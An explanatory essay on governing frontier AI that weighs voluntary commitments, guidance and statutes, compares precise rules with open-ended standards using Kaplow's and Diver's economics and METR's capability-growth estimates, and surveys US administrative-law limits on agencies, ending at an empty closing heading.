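# Soft Guidance or Statute for Governing Frontier AI: What the Evidence Shows

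## The instruments, and why fast-moving AI makes the choice hard

Frontier AI governance is the effort to limit severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. These *frontier models* can write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers for hours at a time, and people can use the same abilities for cyberattacks or weapons. Statutes often define such models by the amount of computing power used to train them. A government can influence the companies that build these models by asking for voluntary commitments and publishing guidance, by interpreting existing laws to cover the new technology, or by passing a new law. Lawyers call instruments that set expectations without direct enforcement *soft law*, and enforceable statutes and regulations *hard law*. Much of the debate over AI policy is about how much a government can achieve before it needs new legislation.

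### From promise to statute

The softest instrument is the *voluntary commitment*, a public promise that no law requires a company to make. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, they promised to publish a *safety framework*, a developer's account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic had issued one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

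A *technical standard* is a specification that an expert or industry body has agreed on. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI systems. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

*Guidance* is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidance on which general-purpose models fall under the EU's AI Act. An *interpretive update* is an agency's new reading of an unchanged legal text. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission announced in February 2024 that a 1991 law on robocalls with "artificial" voices covers AI-generated ones. A *code of practice* is a detailed document that firms may follow to show that they meet a broader legal duty. The EU has one for general-purpose AI.

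Hard law begins with the *regulation*, a binding rule that an agency makes under power from a statute. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services are an example. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, known as SB 53. (The EU calls its AI Act a "regulation", but the European Parliament and the Council passed it, so it belongs with the statutes.)

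| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Days, if it wishes | No one directly; a consumer agency may act if the promise was deceptive |
| Technical standard | The standards body's committees | Usually years | Certifiers, customers and insurers, through their contracts |
| Guidance or interpretive update | The agency | Weeks to months | No one enforces the guidance; the agency enforces the law behind it |
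| Code of practice | Its drafters, with the regulator's approval | Months to years | The regulator enforces the underlying duty |
| Regulation | The agency, usually after public consultation | Often a year or more | The agency and the courts |
| Statute | The legislature | Months to many years | Whomever the statute names; for SB 53, the state attorney general |

Soft instruments can be slow. The engineering society IEEE launched an AI ethics initiative in 2016, but its fourteen planned standards were not due until the end of 2021, according to *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019). South Korea began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007 and had still not posted a final version twelve years later.

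Soft law also tends to become binding. Pasqua traces the AI Act's duties on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Courts can have a similar effect without new legislation by holding a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry accepts. But guidance cannot fill a *statutory gap*, meaning a power or duty that no existing law supplies, because an agency has only the authority its statutes give it.

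### Binding force and precision

Whether a norm binds is a separate question from how precisely it describes the conduct it calls for. People often merge the two, picturing detailed technical mandates when they hear "legislation" and assuming that "flexible" means "voluntary". A speed limit of 70 miles an hour and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed both bind the driver. The first is a *rule*, because lawmakers fix its content in advance, and the second is a *standard*, because someone settles its content later, when applying it to a case. (A standard in this sense is not a technical standard.) *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the same driving example and calls open-ended norms "principles". Rules and standards also place burdens on different people at different times.

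The usual framework for pulling these questions apart comes from international relations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a paper whose five authors include Duncan Snidal, score any legal arrangement on three dimensions:

- Obligation: whether the commitment is legally binding, so that courts or other legal bodies can scrutinize conduct under it.
- Precision: whether the text defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
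- Delegation: whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply the text, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. The first two alone give four kinds of norm.

| | Precise | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | A binding rule: a statutory cap on a pollutant, or a law that orders developers to test for listed dangerous capabilities before release | A binding standard: the Sherman Antitrust Act, or a law that orders developers to keep frontier systems "safe and secure" |
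| Not binding | A precise benchmark: a technical standard that no law requires anyone to follow | A vague pledge: the promise of the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded body, to "maximize the benefits" of AI |

The table omits delegation, which determines much of a binding text's value. The Sherman Act is a short and very general prohibition, yet Abbott and colleagues rank arrangements like it as virtually equal to fully hard law because courts have the authority to interpret it. European competition law began with similarly loose treaty articles, which decades of court judgments and further regulations turned into a detailed body of law. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed binding, exact duties but gave no one significant authority to implement them, so Abbott and colleagues count it as less legalized. A frontier AI statute with exact duties but no agency able to investigate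 would have the same weakness.

As technology changes, rules become outdated more because they are specific than because they are binding. A numerical threshold or prescribed test goes out of date in a voluntary standard just as it does in a statute, which is why Schuett and colleagues warn against overspecification at every level, including voluntary standards. A duty to keep systems "safe and secure" goes out of date more slowly, but it leaves companies less certain what the law requires and makes it harder for regulators to prove a breach.

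### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law call it the *pacing problem* when a technology changes faster than governments can make law about it. In *AI Insurance*, Tournas and Bowman (2021) add that AI makes the lag worse because it has so many applications and crosses borders.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now provides a rough measure of how fast frontier models are improving. It gives them tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach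 up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. The estimate has changed, since METR's first dataset showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, January 2026).

ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend also describes some kinds of work better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

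By the time a law passes, the models on the market may be very different from the ones lawmakers had in mind when they started drafting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's lawmakers finished it in May 2024, 37 months later. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows more than a thousandfold in that time. At the older seven-month rate, it grows about fortyfold. California's legislature took up and passed SB 53 within nine months in 2025, enough time for about two and a half doublings at the current rate. These figures assume a steady trend, which may not hold, and the length of a software task is not a measure of danger.

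In the US Congress, it is often unclear whether a bill will pass at all. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that major technology bills have failed there even with widespread support. Marchant gives the example of nanotechnology in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalled that some participants in discussions fifteen years earlier had insisted that only hard law would work, yet the United States still had no statute specific to the field. The example is weaker evidence for either side than it looks, because the lack of a statute may have done little damage. Tournas and Bowman found no public reports of significant insurance claims over harm to human health from nanomaterials.

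Speed creates a timing problem often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows its effects well enough to steer it sensibly. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and it is expensive to change. Witnesses before the UK House of Lords warned in 2018 that prescriptive AI legislation could be almost out of date by the time it took effect. The Lords instead recommended a voluntary code, which could later become the basis for a statute. Waiting can also lead to bad law. Marchant, who was skeptical of early regulation, expected that a disaster would set off a "drastic and no doubt poorly-matched regulatory response". Frontier AI makes both problems worse, because evidence about a given generation of models loses value within months, and several more doublings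 occur while a legislature waits for better evidence.

### Three positions

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thinks governments should start with soft law because little else is available in time. He argues that AI cuts across industries and agencies, and that many of its risks fall outside any existing regulator's jurisdiction. Soft law can be revised quickly, several versions can run side by side, and it can apply across borders. Marchant calls it a second-best solution that is "often the only game in town, at least initially", and would still pursue regulation of particular applications where feasible. He would address its main defect, weak enforcement, through indirect pressure. Insurers can make risk management a condition of cover, research funders can attach conditions to grants, and business partners can demand certification. In the Carnegie Council essay,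 he cites stem cell research as a model, since leading journals in that field publish only authors who show that they followed agreed standards. He concedes that AI is a harder case because companies would have to give up profits to follow some guidelines.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion but puts more emphasis on innovation and competition with China. He wants best practices to emerge from the bottom up, through professional bodies, audits and discussions convened by government. If a developer breaks its promises about safety or fairness, existing law can deal with it afterwards through the courts, consumer protection law and product recall powers. Thierer accepts that some further restrictions in advance "may eventually become more necessary", but he would exhaust existing remedies before adding new rules and agencies.

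Jonas Schuett and his co-authors, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recommend that policymakers first mandate high-level principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and then move toward more specific rules as best practices emerge. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how each company complies, and governments would urgently build the expertise to judge the results. The right level of detail already differs between duties. Reporting duties can be quite specific now because governments know roughly what information they want, but a law prescribing exact methods for testing dangerous capabilities would lock in those methods while the science is still immature.

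Their case rests on seven stated assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can nonetheless judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
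- The few companies at the frontier can cope with legal uncertainty.

According to the paper, anyone who rejects one of these might reasonably prefer more rules from the start. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules toward principles.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants enforceable federal rules now. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* starts from the observation that no law on the books requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It charges that in the past two years all three of the top developers have weakened or sidestepped the safety promises they had made, with no external standard to stop them. ARI sets six minimum conditions for a federal law:

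- Developers do not set the safety standards alone.
- Standards are mandatory, and government has the final authority to set and enforce them.
- Models pass substantive, transparent evaluation before release, and testing continues afterwards.
- A clear procedure exists to restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.
- Independent checks verify compliance, with government doing the checking until a private market for it develops.
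- *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, stays narrow, and does not happen at all unless the other five conditions are met.

ARI accepts that the companies have deep technical expertise and wants that expertise to inform the rules. But it objects to letting those who might gain from weak oversight write the rules that bind them.

### What it means to suffice

We cannot tell whether an instrument works from its legal form. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether harder law produces more of it. The claim that soft law or existing law suffices for frontier AI is therefore a claim about results, and it has four parts.

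Companies have to follow the norm even when doing so takes money or time, not merely endorse it. Tournas and Bowman report critics' complaint that soft law encourages token compliance and puts conscientious firms at a disadvantage.

The public also has to be able to check whether soft-law programs deliver what they promise. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 such programs for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they did. Access for outside experts only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could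 publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers could not examine much of the basis for those conclusions.

The arrangement has to last through changes of management, government and market conditions. A company can quickly withdraw a promise, and guidance that is easy for an agency to update is also easy for the next administration to revoke.

Finally, the instrument has to reach companies that would never have volunteered. Marchant says the "good guys" comply with soft law and the "bad guys" do not. In many industries, a code that covers most firms prevents most of the harm, but a single frontier AI developer outside the code could cause the disaster that the others had agreed to guard against.

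## The economics of precise rules and open-ended standards

A legislature that decides to bind frontier developers must also choose how precisely to define their obligations. Economists treat the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of who works out what the law requires, and when.

### Paying in advance or case by case

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave the economic argument its usual form. There are costs when lawmakers write a legal command, when people decide how to act under it, and when a court or agency later judges what they did. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers must first find out which conduct is harmful and agree on a line. A standard such as "take reasonable care" needs little research to write, but every company then has to predict what a court would call reasonable, and the court has to investigate the same question when a case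 arrives.

Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, while a standard requires extra work with every decision, so the choice between them depends heavily on how often the question comes up. If thousands of firms face the same question each year, it is wasteful for each of them to hire lawyers to answer it. If the question comes up twice in a decade, lawmakers may waste effort researching and writing a detailed rule.

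Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do. A small company may never pay for a legal opinion on what "reasonable" testing means. A standard can therefore lose some of its effect on conduct even if the court eventually reaches the right answer.

A simple condition brings these considerations together. A rule is the better choice when its extra drafting cost is below

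**n × L × [(s − r) + (e_s − e_r)]**

where

- n is the number of decisions a year that the norm governs;
- L is the number of years before the rule is outdated;
- s and r are the costs per decision of applying the standard and the rule, counting what both companies and officials spend;
- e_s and e_r are the expected harm per decision from bad fit under the standard and the rule, meaning the harm that results when a norm allows what it should forbid or forbids what it should allow.

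The difference s − r is what a rule saves in legal and regulatory work each time someone applies it. The difference e_s − e_r is what it saves in errors, and it is negative if the rule fits worse than the standard would. (The condition ignores interest and the cost of amending the rule later.)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule on testing models before release costs $20 million more to draft than a general duty to test them adequately, but $100,000 less to apply per decision, and that expected errors are equal. With 40 release decisions a year, the rule saves $4 million annually and has to last five years to break even. With 4,000, it saves $400 million annually and breaks even in about two and a half weeks.

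Suppose the rule fits worse, so that e_r exceeds e_s by $100,000. The extra errors then cancel the saving, the term in square brackets is zero, and the rule never recovers its drafting cost, however long it lasts or however often companies use it. If the gap in errors widens to $150,000, each decision under the rule loses $50,000, and 4,000 decisions a year lose $200 million. Frequent use favors a rule only if the rule fits well enough that the saving on each decision exceeds the cost of the extra errors.

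The most serious decisions in frontier AI are much more like the case with 40 decisions, because only a few companies build these models and each makes a limited number of major releases. Five years is also a long time for a testing rule to stay useful. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, it will double more than sixteen times in that period. Even at METR's older rate of seven months, it would double more than eight times. If a bad release decision could contribute to a disaster, the error terms are far larger than anyone's legal fees, but nobody can estimate them well. The case for a rule is stronger for routine duties that come up constantly, such as labeling AI-generated content.

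### Rules that catch too much or too little

A rule is *over-inclusive* if it covers conduct that does no harm, and *under-inclusive* if it misses conduct that does. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver showed how hard it is to avoid both. His example is the US rule that required commercial pilots to retire at 60. He supposes that the policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. The law could ban pilots from flying once they turn 60, ban anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", or use tables to disqualify pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

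Diver judges each draft on three qualities:

- Transparency: whether the words have a settled meaning for the people who must follow them.
- Accessibility: whether people can apply the text to a real situation without much difficulty or effort.
- Congruence: whether the results match what the policymaker wanted.

The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may let some unsafe pilots of 55 keep flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems closest to the policymaker's aim, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables are objective and perhaps accurate, but laborious to use. Adding exceptions moves the problem, because if robust pilots over 60 may keep flying, someone has to define "robust". Defining it as "reasonably healthy" would be vague, and requiring pilots to run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with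 flying an airplane.

Standards also produce errors. Diver argues that their vagueness invites misinterpretation, so a lawmaker who replaces a standard with a rule may simply exchange errors in application for errors in drafting. For example, a developer required to keep its systems "safe and secure" may sincerely conclude that its existing practices are enough.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when someone settles its content as separate questions. The birthday limit and the medical tables are both rules because lawmakers fix them in advance, but the limit is simple and the tables are detailed. Many complaints about rules that catch too much are really about simple rules, and lawmakers could address them by adding detail if they were willing to bear the expense.

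Compute thresholds, which several laws use to define frontier models, are a simple rule of this kind. Schuett and colleagues point out that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn only a proxy for risk. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be more congruent, but developers often cannot predict those capabilities before training, so they would not know in time whether the law applied to them. Schuett and colleagues describe a compromise that uses compute as a first filter and then requires a risk assessment. The outcome of that assessment determines any further duties, which makes this second stage closer to a standard.

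Rules can also fit worse over time because companies adapt to them. Schuett and colleagues cite the emissions scandal in which Volkswagen installed software that detected the official test and cut pollution only while it was running. An AI developer could similarly tune a model to do well on a prescribed set of questions without making it any safer. The value of e_r when a rule takes effect may therefore poorly predict its value two years later.

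Diver thought the right level of precision depended on the circumstances, and he called generalizations about it "inherently suspect". He had studied the question for ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, which generally favored precision. He thought clear rules matter most where people can easily hide violations, as in the transport of hazardous chemicals, and where officials handle many cases. Of four agencies he had studied, the mine safety agency had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for penalties. He expected lawmakers to choose flexible or intricate formulas where misclassification would have serious consequences.

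Diver also explained why the criteria for granting a license tend to be looser than outright prohibitions. Licensing officials decide relatively few cases, with high stakes, and have to predict how something large and complicated will turn out. Approving the release of a frontier model would be a decision of that type. A duty to report the theft of a model is more like the transport of chemicals, because a company could easily conceal the theft. On Diver's reasoning, one statute could sensibly set vague criteria for approving releases and exact rules for reporting thefts.

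Laws may also be vague because the people writing them could not agree on anything more precise. Agreement gets harder as more people with different values take part, so Diver expected legislatures and multi-member commissions to prefer open-ended wording, especially if a smaller group will fill in the details later. A statute requiring developers to act "responsibly" may therefore reflect disagreement among legislators rather than a considered judgment about changing technology.

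### Writing the rule now or later

Besides adopting a rule or a standard now, lawmakers can wait, which brings back the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's answer, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), was to stop relying on forecasts, choose options that can be easily corrected, and look for mistakes early. That advice counts against AI laws that lead a whole industry to invest in one method of compliance before anyone knows whether it works.

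Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open *option value*. The illustrative testing rule shows how large it can be. Suppose the rule has an even chance of lasting ten years, because testing methods have settled, and an even chance of being outdated after one. With 40 decisions a year and equal errors, it would save either $40 million or $4 million, an average of $22 million. After the $20 million drafting cost, the expected gain is $2 million, so the rule passes the test above.

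But suppose lawmakers keep the general duty to test adequately for one more year, and by then know whether methods have settled. If they have, lawmakers write the rule, save $36 million over the remaining nine years and come out $16 million ahead. If methods are still changing, lawmakers don't write the rule and lose nothing. The expected gain from waiting is $8 million, which is $6 million more than from acting now, even though writing the rule now looked worthwhile.

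This result depends on a binding general duty being in force during the year of waiting, so that lawmakers postpone only the details. If there is no law at all that year, the benefit of waiting disappears once the extra harm, minus what companies save on compliance, exceeds $6 million. Some harm is also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Restraint keeps options open when a mistake would be permanent, so the argument can favor early law as easily as late law.

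Another option is to legislate now, but only for a few years. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislatures should by default prefer expiring laws when they respond to newly recognized risks. A temporary law limits how long a mistake can last and makes legislators reconsider it once they know more. It also shifts the burden of assembling a majority from opponents who want to repeal the law to supporters who want to keep it.

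That is a drawback in a legislature that struggles to pass anything, because a good law may lapse just because of deadlock. Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance, and companies have less reason to invest in compliance if the duty may soon disappear. In the example with 40 decisions a year, a rule that expired after three years would have saved only $12 million, less than the $20 million it cost to draft. Expiry dates therefore suit cheap, uncertain provisions better than expensive ones that need time to recover their cost.

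### Applying the theory to nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues turn these considerations into questions for policymakers. To set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behavior would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how far companies' incentives already match the public interest. Most of these questions correspond to the condition above. A poorly understood risk means a high e_r, and a strong need for certainty usually means a high s. They also ask who should supply the detail, which the condition does not address. That depends on which body has the expertise and the right incentives, how quickly it can update its text, and whether anyone can supervise it.

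They then apply the questions to nine practices from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a paper the British government published before its 2023 AI summit.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities | Abstract | Experts disagree about which measures suit which capabilities | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
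| Model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Abstract | The science is immature | Developers, who know their own models best |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | AI security is new, but national security experts know a lot about similar threats | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from those experts |
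| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in the models | Software companies have established reward programs to copy | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Identifiers for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Usable standards exist in other fields | Standards bodies, with room for developers' expertise |
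| Research on AI risks | Abstract, except on access for outside researchers | Experts disagree about priorities | Government institutes for broad areas; researchers for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing | Standards bodies for objectives; developers for methods |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | The risks in a dataset are still unclear | Developers, under high-level principles |

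The specific entries mostly cover problems similar to ones someone has already solved. Software companies have long rewarded outsiders who report security flaws, for instance, so lawmakers can copy proven terms such as legal protection for researchers and a deadline after which they may publish. AI security is as young a field as model evaluation, but experts have still drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines for it, probably because they could adapt what they knew about spies and hackers. How specific a government's rules can be depends on what its experts know, which the newness of the technology only roughly indicates.

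Evaluation is the clearest example of how a precise rule could do harm. Testers have to draw out a model's hidden abilities with careful prompts, extra tools or further training, a process known as *elicitation*. The methods that work can differ considerably between models. A developer could therefore comply with a fixed protocol and miss a dangerous ability that its own staff would otherwise have found. Schuett and colleagues extend this caution even to the benchmarks and guidance that NIST, the US government's standards agency, was to write.

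Even an abstract legal duty to run evaluations could name the kinds of capability to test for, require independent testers and oblige companies to consider the results before release. For the policies in the table's first row, Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul.

Schuett and colleagues reached these conclusions through structured judgment. They did not estimate costs or compare outcomes under different laws, and they call their framework "a rather coarse tool". The British list was already fairly specific, which could have biased the results toward rules, so they described each practice as abstractly as they could. Several of the ratings depend on the state of the science in 2024. If best practices for evaluation emerge, the answers to the same questions would support more specific requirements.

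Their advice to begin with principles depends on strong oversight. They would give regulators the power to investigate and correct bad practices. Before releasing a new frontier system, developers might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Outside auditors would check whether companies had followed their own policies.

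The EU combines some of the advantages of precise rules and open-ended standards. If a company follows a technical standard from an officially appointed body, the authorities presume it has met the legal duty behind that standard. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. Companies that want certainty can get it this way, and others can comply in their own way. But a company may choose the official route precisely when its model has dangers the technical standard doesn't cover. The regulator therefore needs to keep control over which technical standards earn the presumption, which Schuett and colleagues say regulators can do.

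### Black's paradoxes and the shortage of expert regulators

Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that principles often produce the opposite of what their supporters want. Her subject was British financial supervision before the 2008 crisis, but several of her paradoxes apply to AI.

Principles may start out general but become as detailed as any rulebook, because firms ask what they mean and the regulator answers with guidance and enforcement decisions. Schuett and colleagues want something like this, since they expect the regime to become more rule-based as regulators learn. But detail can accumulate informally, without the public consultation that usually comes before a regulation, and newcomers may struggle to find it.

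Freedom to choose a method can also make firms more cautious and more alike. Schuett and colleagues expect principles to encourage companies to invent better safety measures, but Black warned that uncertain firms may stick to whatever the regulator has already accepted. This risk seems serious with so few developers. If a regulator approves one company's safety framework, the easiest course for the others is to submit a very similar one.

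Principles are also difficult to enforce. Nobody takes a principle seriously if the regulator never enforces it, but firms that face penalties for breaches they could not have foreseen will demand precise rules. Schuett and colleagues reply that frontier developers, with millions of customers and valuations in the billions, can tolerate the uncertainty. This argument is persuasive for the largest companies but less so for a small laboratory that catches up with them.

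Black's paradox about trust is the hardest to resolve. Principles are supposed to build trust between regulators and firms, but they work well only if some trust already exists. Schuett and colleagues want a collaborative relationship because regulators need information that only the companies have. They also assume that the companies' incentives diverge from the public interest, and they admit that it is unclear whether this favors rules or principles. A company that nobody trusts to interpret a principle might game a rule instead. They propose verifying what companies do, which requires regulators who understand the companies' work.

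Such regulators are scarce, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. Schuett and colleagues reply that it is much easier to judge a company's safety practices than to specify them, that regulators can call on independent experts, and that governments should urgently build up their own staff. The first reply is plausible, because an examiner can find a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. But Schuett and colleagues offer no direct evidence that regulators can reliably find flaws in the safety practices for frontier models, which may include tests that nobody ran.

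Developers also know better than their regulators what another month of testing would cost or find. Kaplow's analysis leaves out this advantage because it treats the costs of precautions as public knowledge. Under a standard, developers can use what they know to argue that further testing would have been unreasonable, which is harder to do under a fixed rule.

When officials lack expertise, standards are therefore easier to write, but rules are easier to enforce. US nuclear regulators could begin with detailed rules partly because the technology came out of the military, and the government initially knew more about it than industry did. AI regulators are starting out knowing less than industry. If governments pass broad principles and never hire people who can assess compliance, developers will in effect judge their own compliance, and the binding law will work much like a voluntary commitment.

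The fallback is a set of cruder rules that officials can check without much expertise. Schuett and colleagues mention limits on training compute, lists of forbidden capabilities and lists of permitted training procedures, though they do not favor this approach at present. Such rules would stop some harmless projects. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to allow a dangerous model than to block a safe one, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will reach different conclusions.

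### What the theory assumes about enforcement

Everything above concerns how precise a norm should be and doesn't settle whether it should be binding. Kaplow compares commands that an adjudicator will eventually apply. Schuett and colleagues explicitly set aside how binding requirements are and how governments enforce them.

Suppose the rule in the testing example is voluntary and companies follow it in only 20 of the 40 release decisions each year. It now saves $2 million a year instead of $4 million and takes ten years to break even. That calculation is correct, but it leaves out the other 20 decisions, where the main danger may be. Making the rule binding would be worthwhile if the harm it prevented in those decisions exceeded the cost of compliance and enforcement, but the condition includes neither. If the companies that ignore the rule are also the most reckless, the benefit of binding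 them is larger than their number suggests. To estimate that benefit, a government needs evidence of how companies behave with and without compulsion.

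## What agencies can do under existing law

A government may not need a new statute to compel frontier developers to act, because agencies already have broad powers over companies, trade and public contracts. The limits of those powers depend on administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. In the United States, the main administrative law statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946.

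### What binds the public

To create a binding duty, a US agency normally has to publish a draft regulation, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones before it issues the final text, a process called *notice and comment*. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), quoting an earlier case, that regulations issued this way have the "force and effect of law".

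Agencies can issue guidance without going through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The guidance can be an *interpretive rule*, which explains what existing law means, or a *policy statement*, which explains how the agency plans to use its discretion. If an agency later takes a company to court, it can't win just by showing that the company ignored the guidance.

A court can strike down a document labeled "guidance" for skipping notice and comment if officials treat it as mandatory in practice. But a company may struggle to get a court to hear its challenge, because courts generally review only *final agency action*. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), such an action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences, and a lot of guidance fails the second part of the test. An agency's decision not to enforce a law is even harder to challenge, because courts have presumed since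 *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review such decisions.

### From Perez to McLaughlin

The Supreme Court's decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* made guidance much easier for agencies to change. In 2006, the Labor Department advised that mortgage loan officers fell outside federal overtime law, and in 2010 it reversed that position without seeking public comment. A trade association sued, relying on a doctrine of the federal appeals court in Washington that required notice and comment before an agency significantly revised an interpretation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the doctrine because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require notice and comment when an agency first issues an interpretation, and therefore doesn't require it for a revision (SCOTUSblog, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*).

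Three concurring opinions in *Perez* warned of agencies "self-dealing", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Administrative Law Leading Case*. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, so an agency could put a vague rule through notice and comment, then supply the real content in a guidance document that courts would respect.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) preserved but narrowed courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. A court can defer only if the regulation remains genuinely ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgment. A reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects gets no deference. An agency that wrote "adequate testing" into an AI regulation therefore could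 not count on courts to accept its later interpretation of the phrase.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had exceeded its authority under the Clean Air Act. The Act told the agency to base certain limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency relied on those words to shift electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The majority was suspicious partly because the agency had found such a large power in a little-used section of an old statute. A licensing scheme for frontier models that relied on a general consumer or defense law would invite the same objection.

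Agencies lost a more general source of flexibility when the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Since 1984, *Chevron* had required courts to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* still stand.

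Judges may also find an agency's view persuasive, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, but this may not help much with AI. The Court noted that judges had historically given special respect to interpretations that agencies issued around the time a statute passed and kept consistent afterwards. An agency that applies a law from 1914 or 1950 to frontier models can hardly claim that its interpretation dates from the law's passage. Its view may carry more weight on technical facts, since the Court accepted that an interpretation can be "especially informative" if it rests on the agency's expertise, but this is little use to an agency with few AI experts.

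Two later rulings have made agency decisions easier to challenge. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Court held that the six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation injures the company that is suing. A new AI developer can therefore challenge a regulation issued long before the company existed. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) involved the same 1991 telephone law that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has applied to AI-generated voices. The Court held that a trial judge in a lawsuit under that law doesn't have to follow the FCC's reading of it. So a company sued over AI robocalls can ask the judge to interpret the law's word "artificial" afresh, despite the FCC's announcement about AI voices.

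### Do these cases force legislatures to act?

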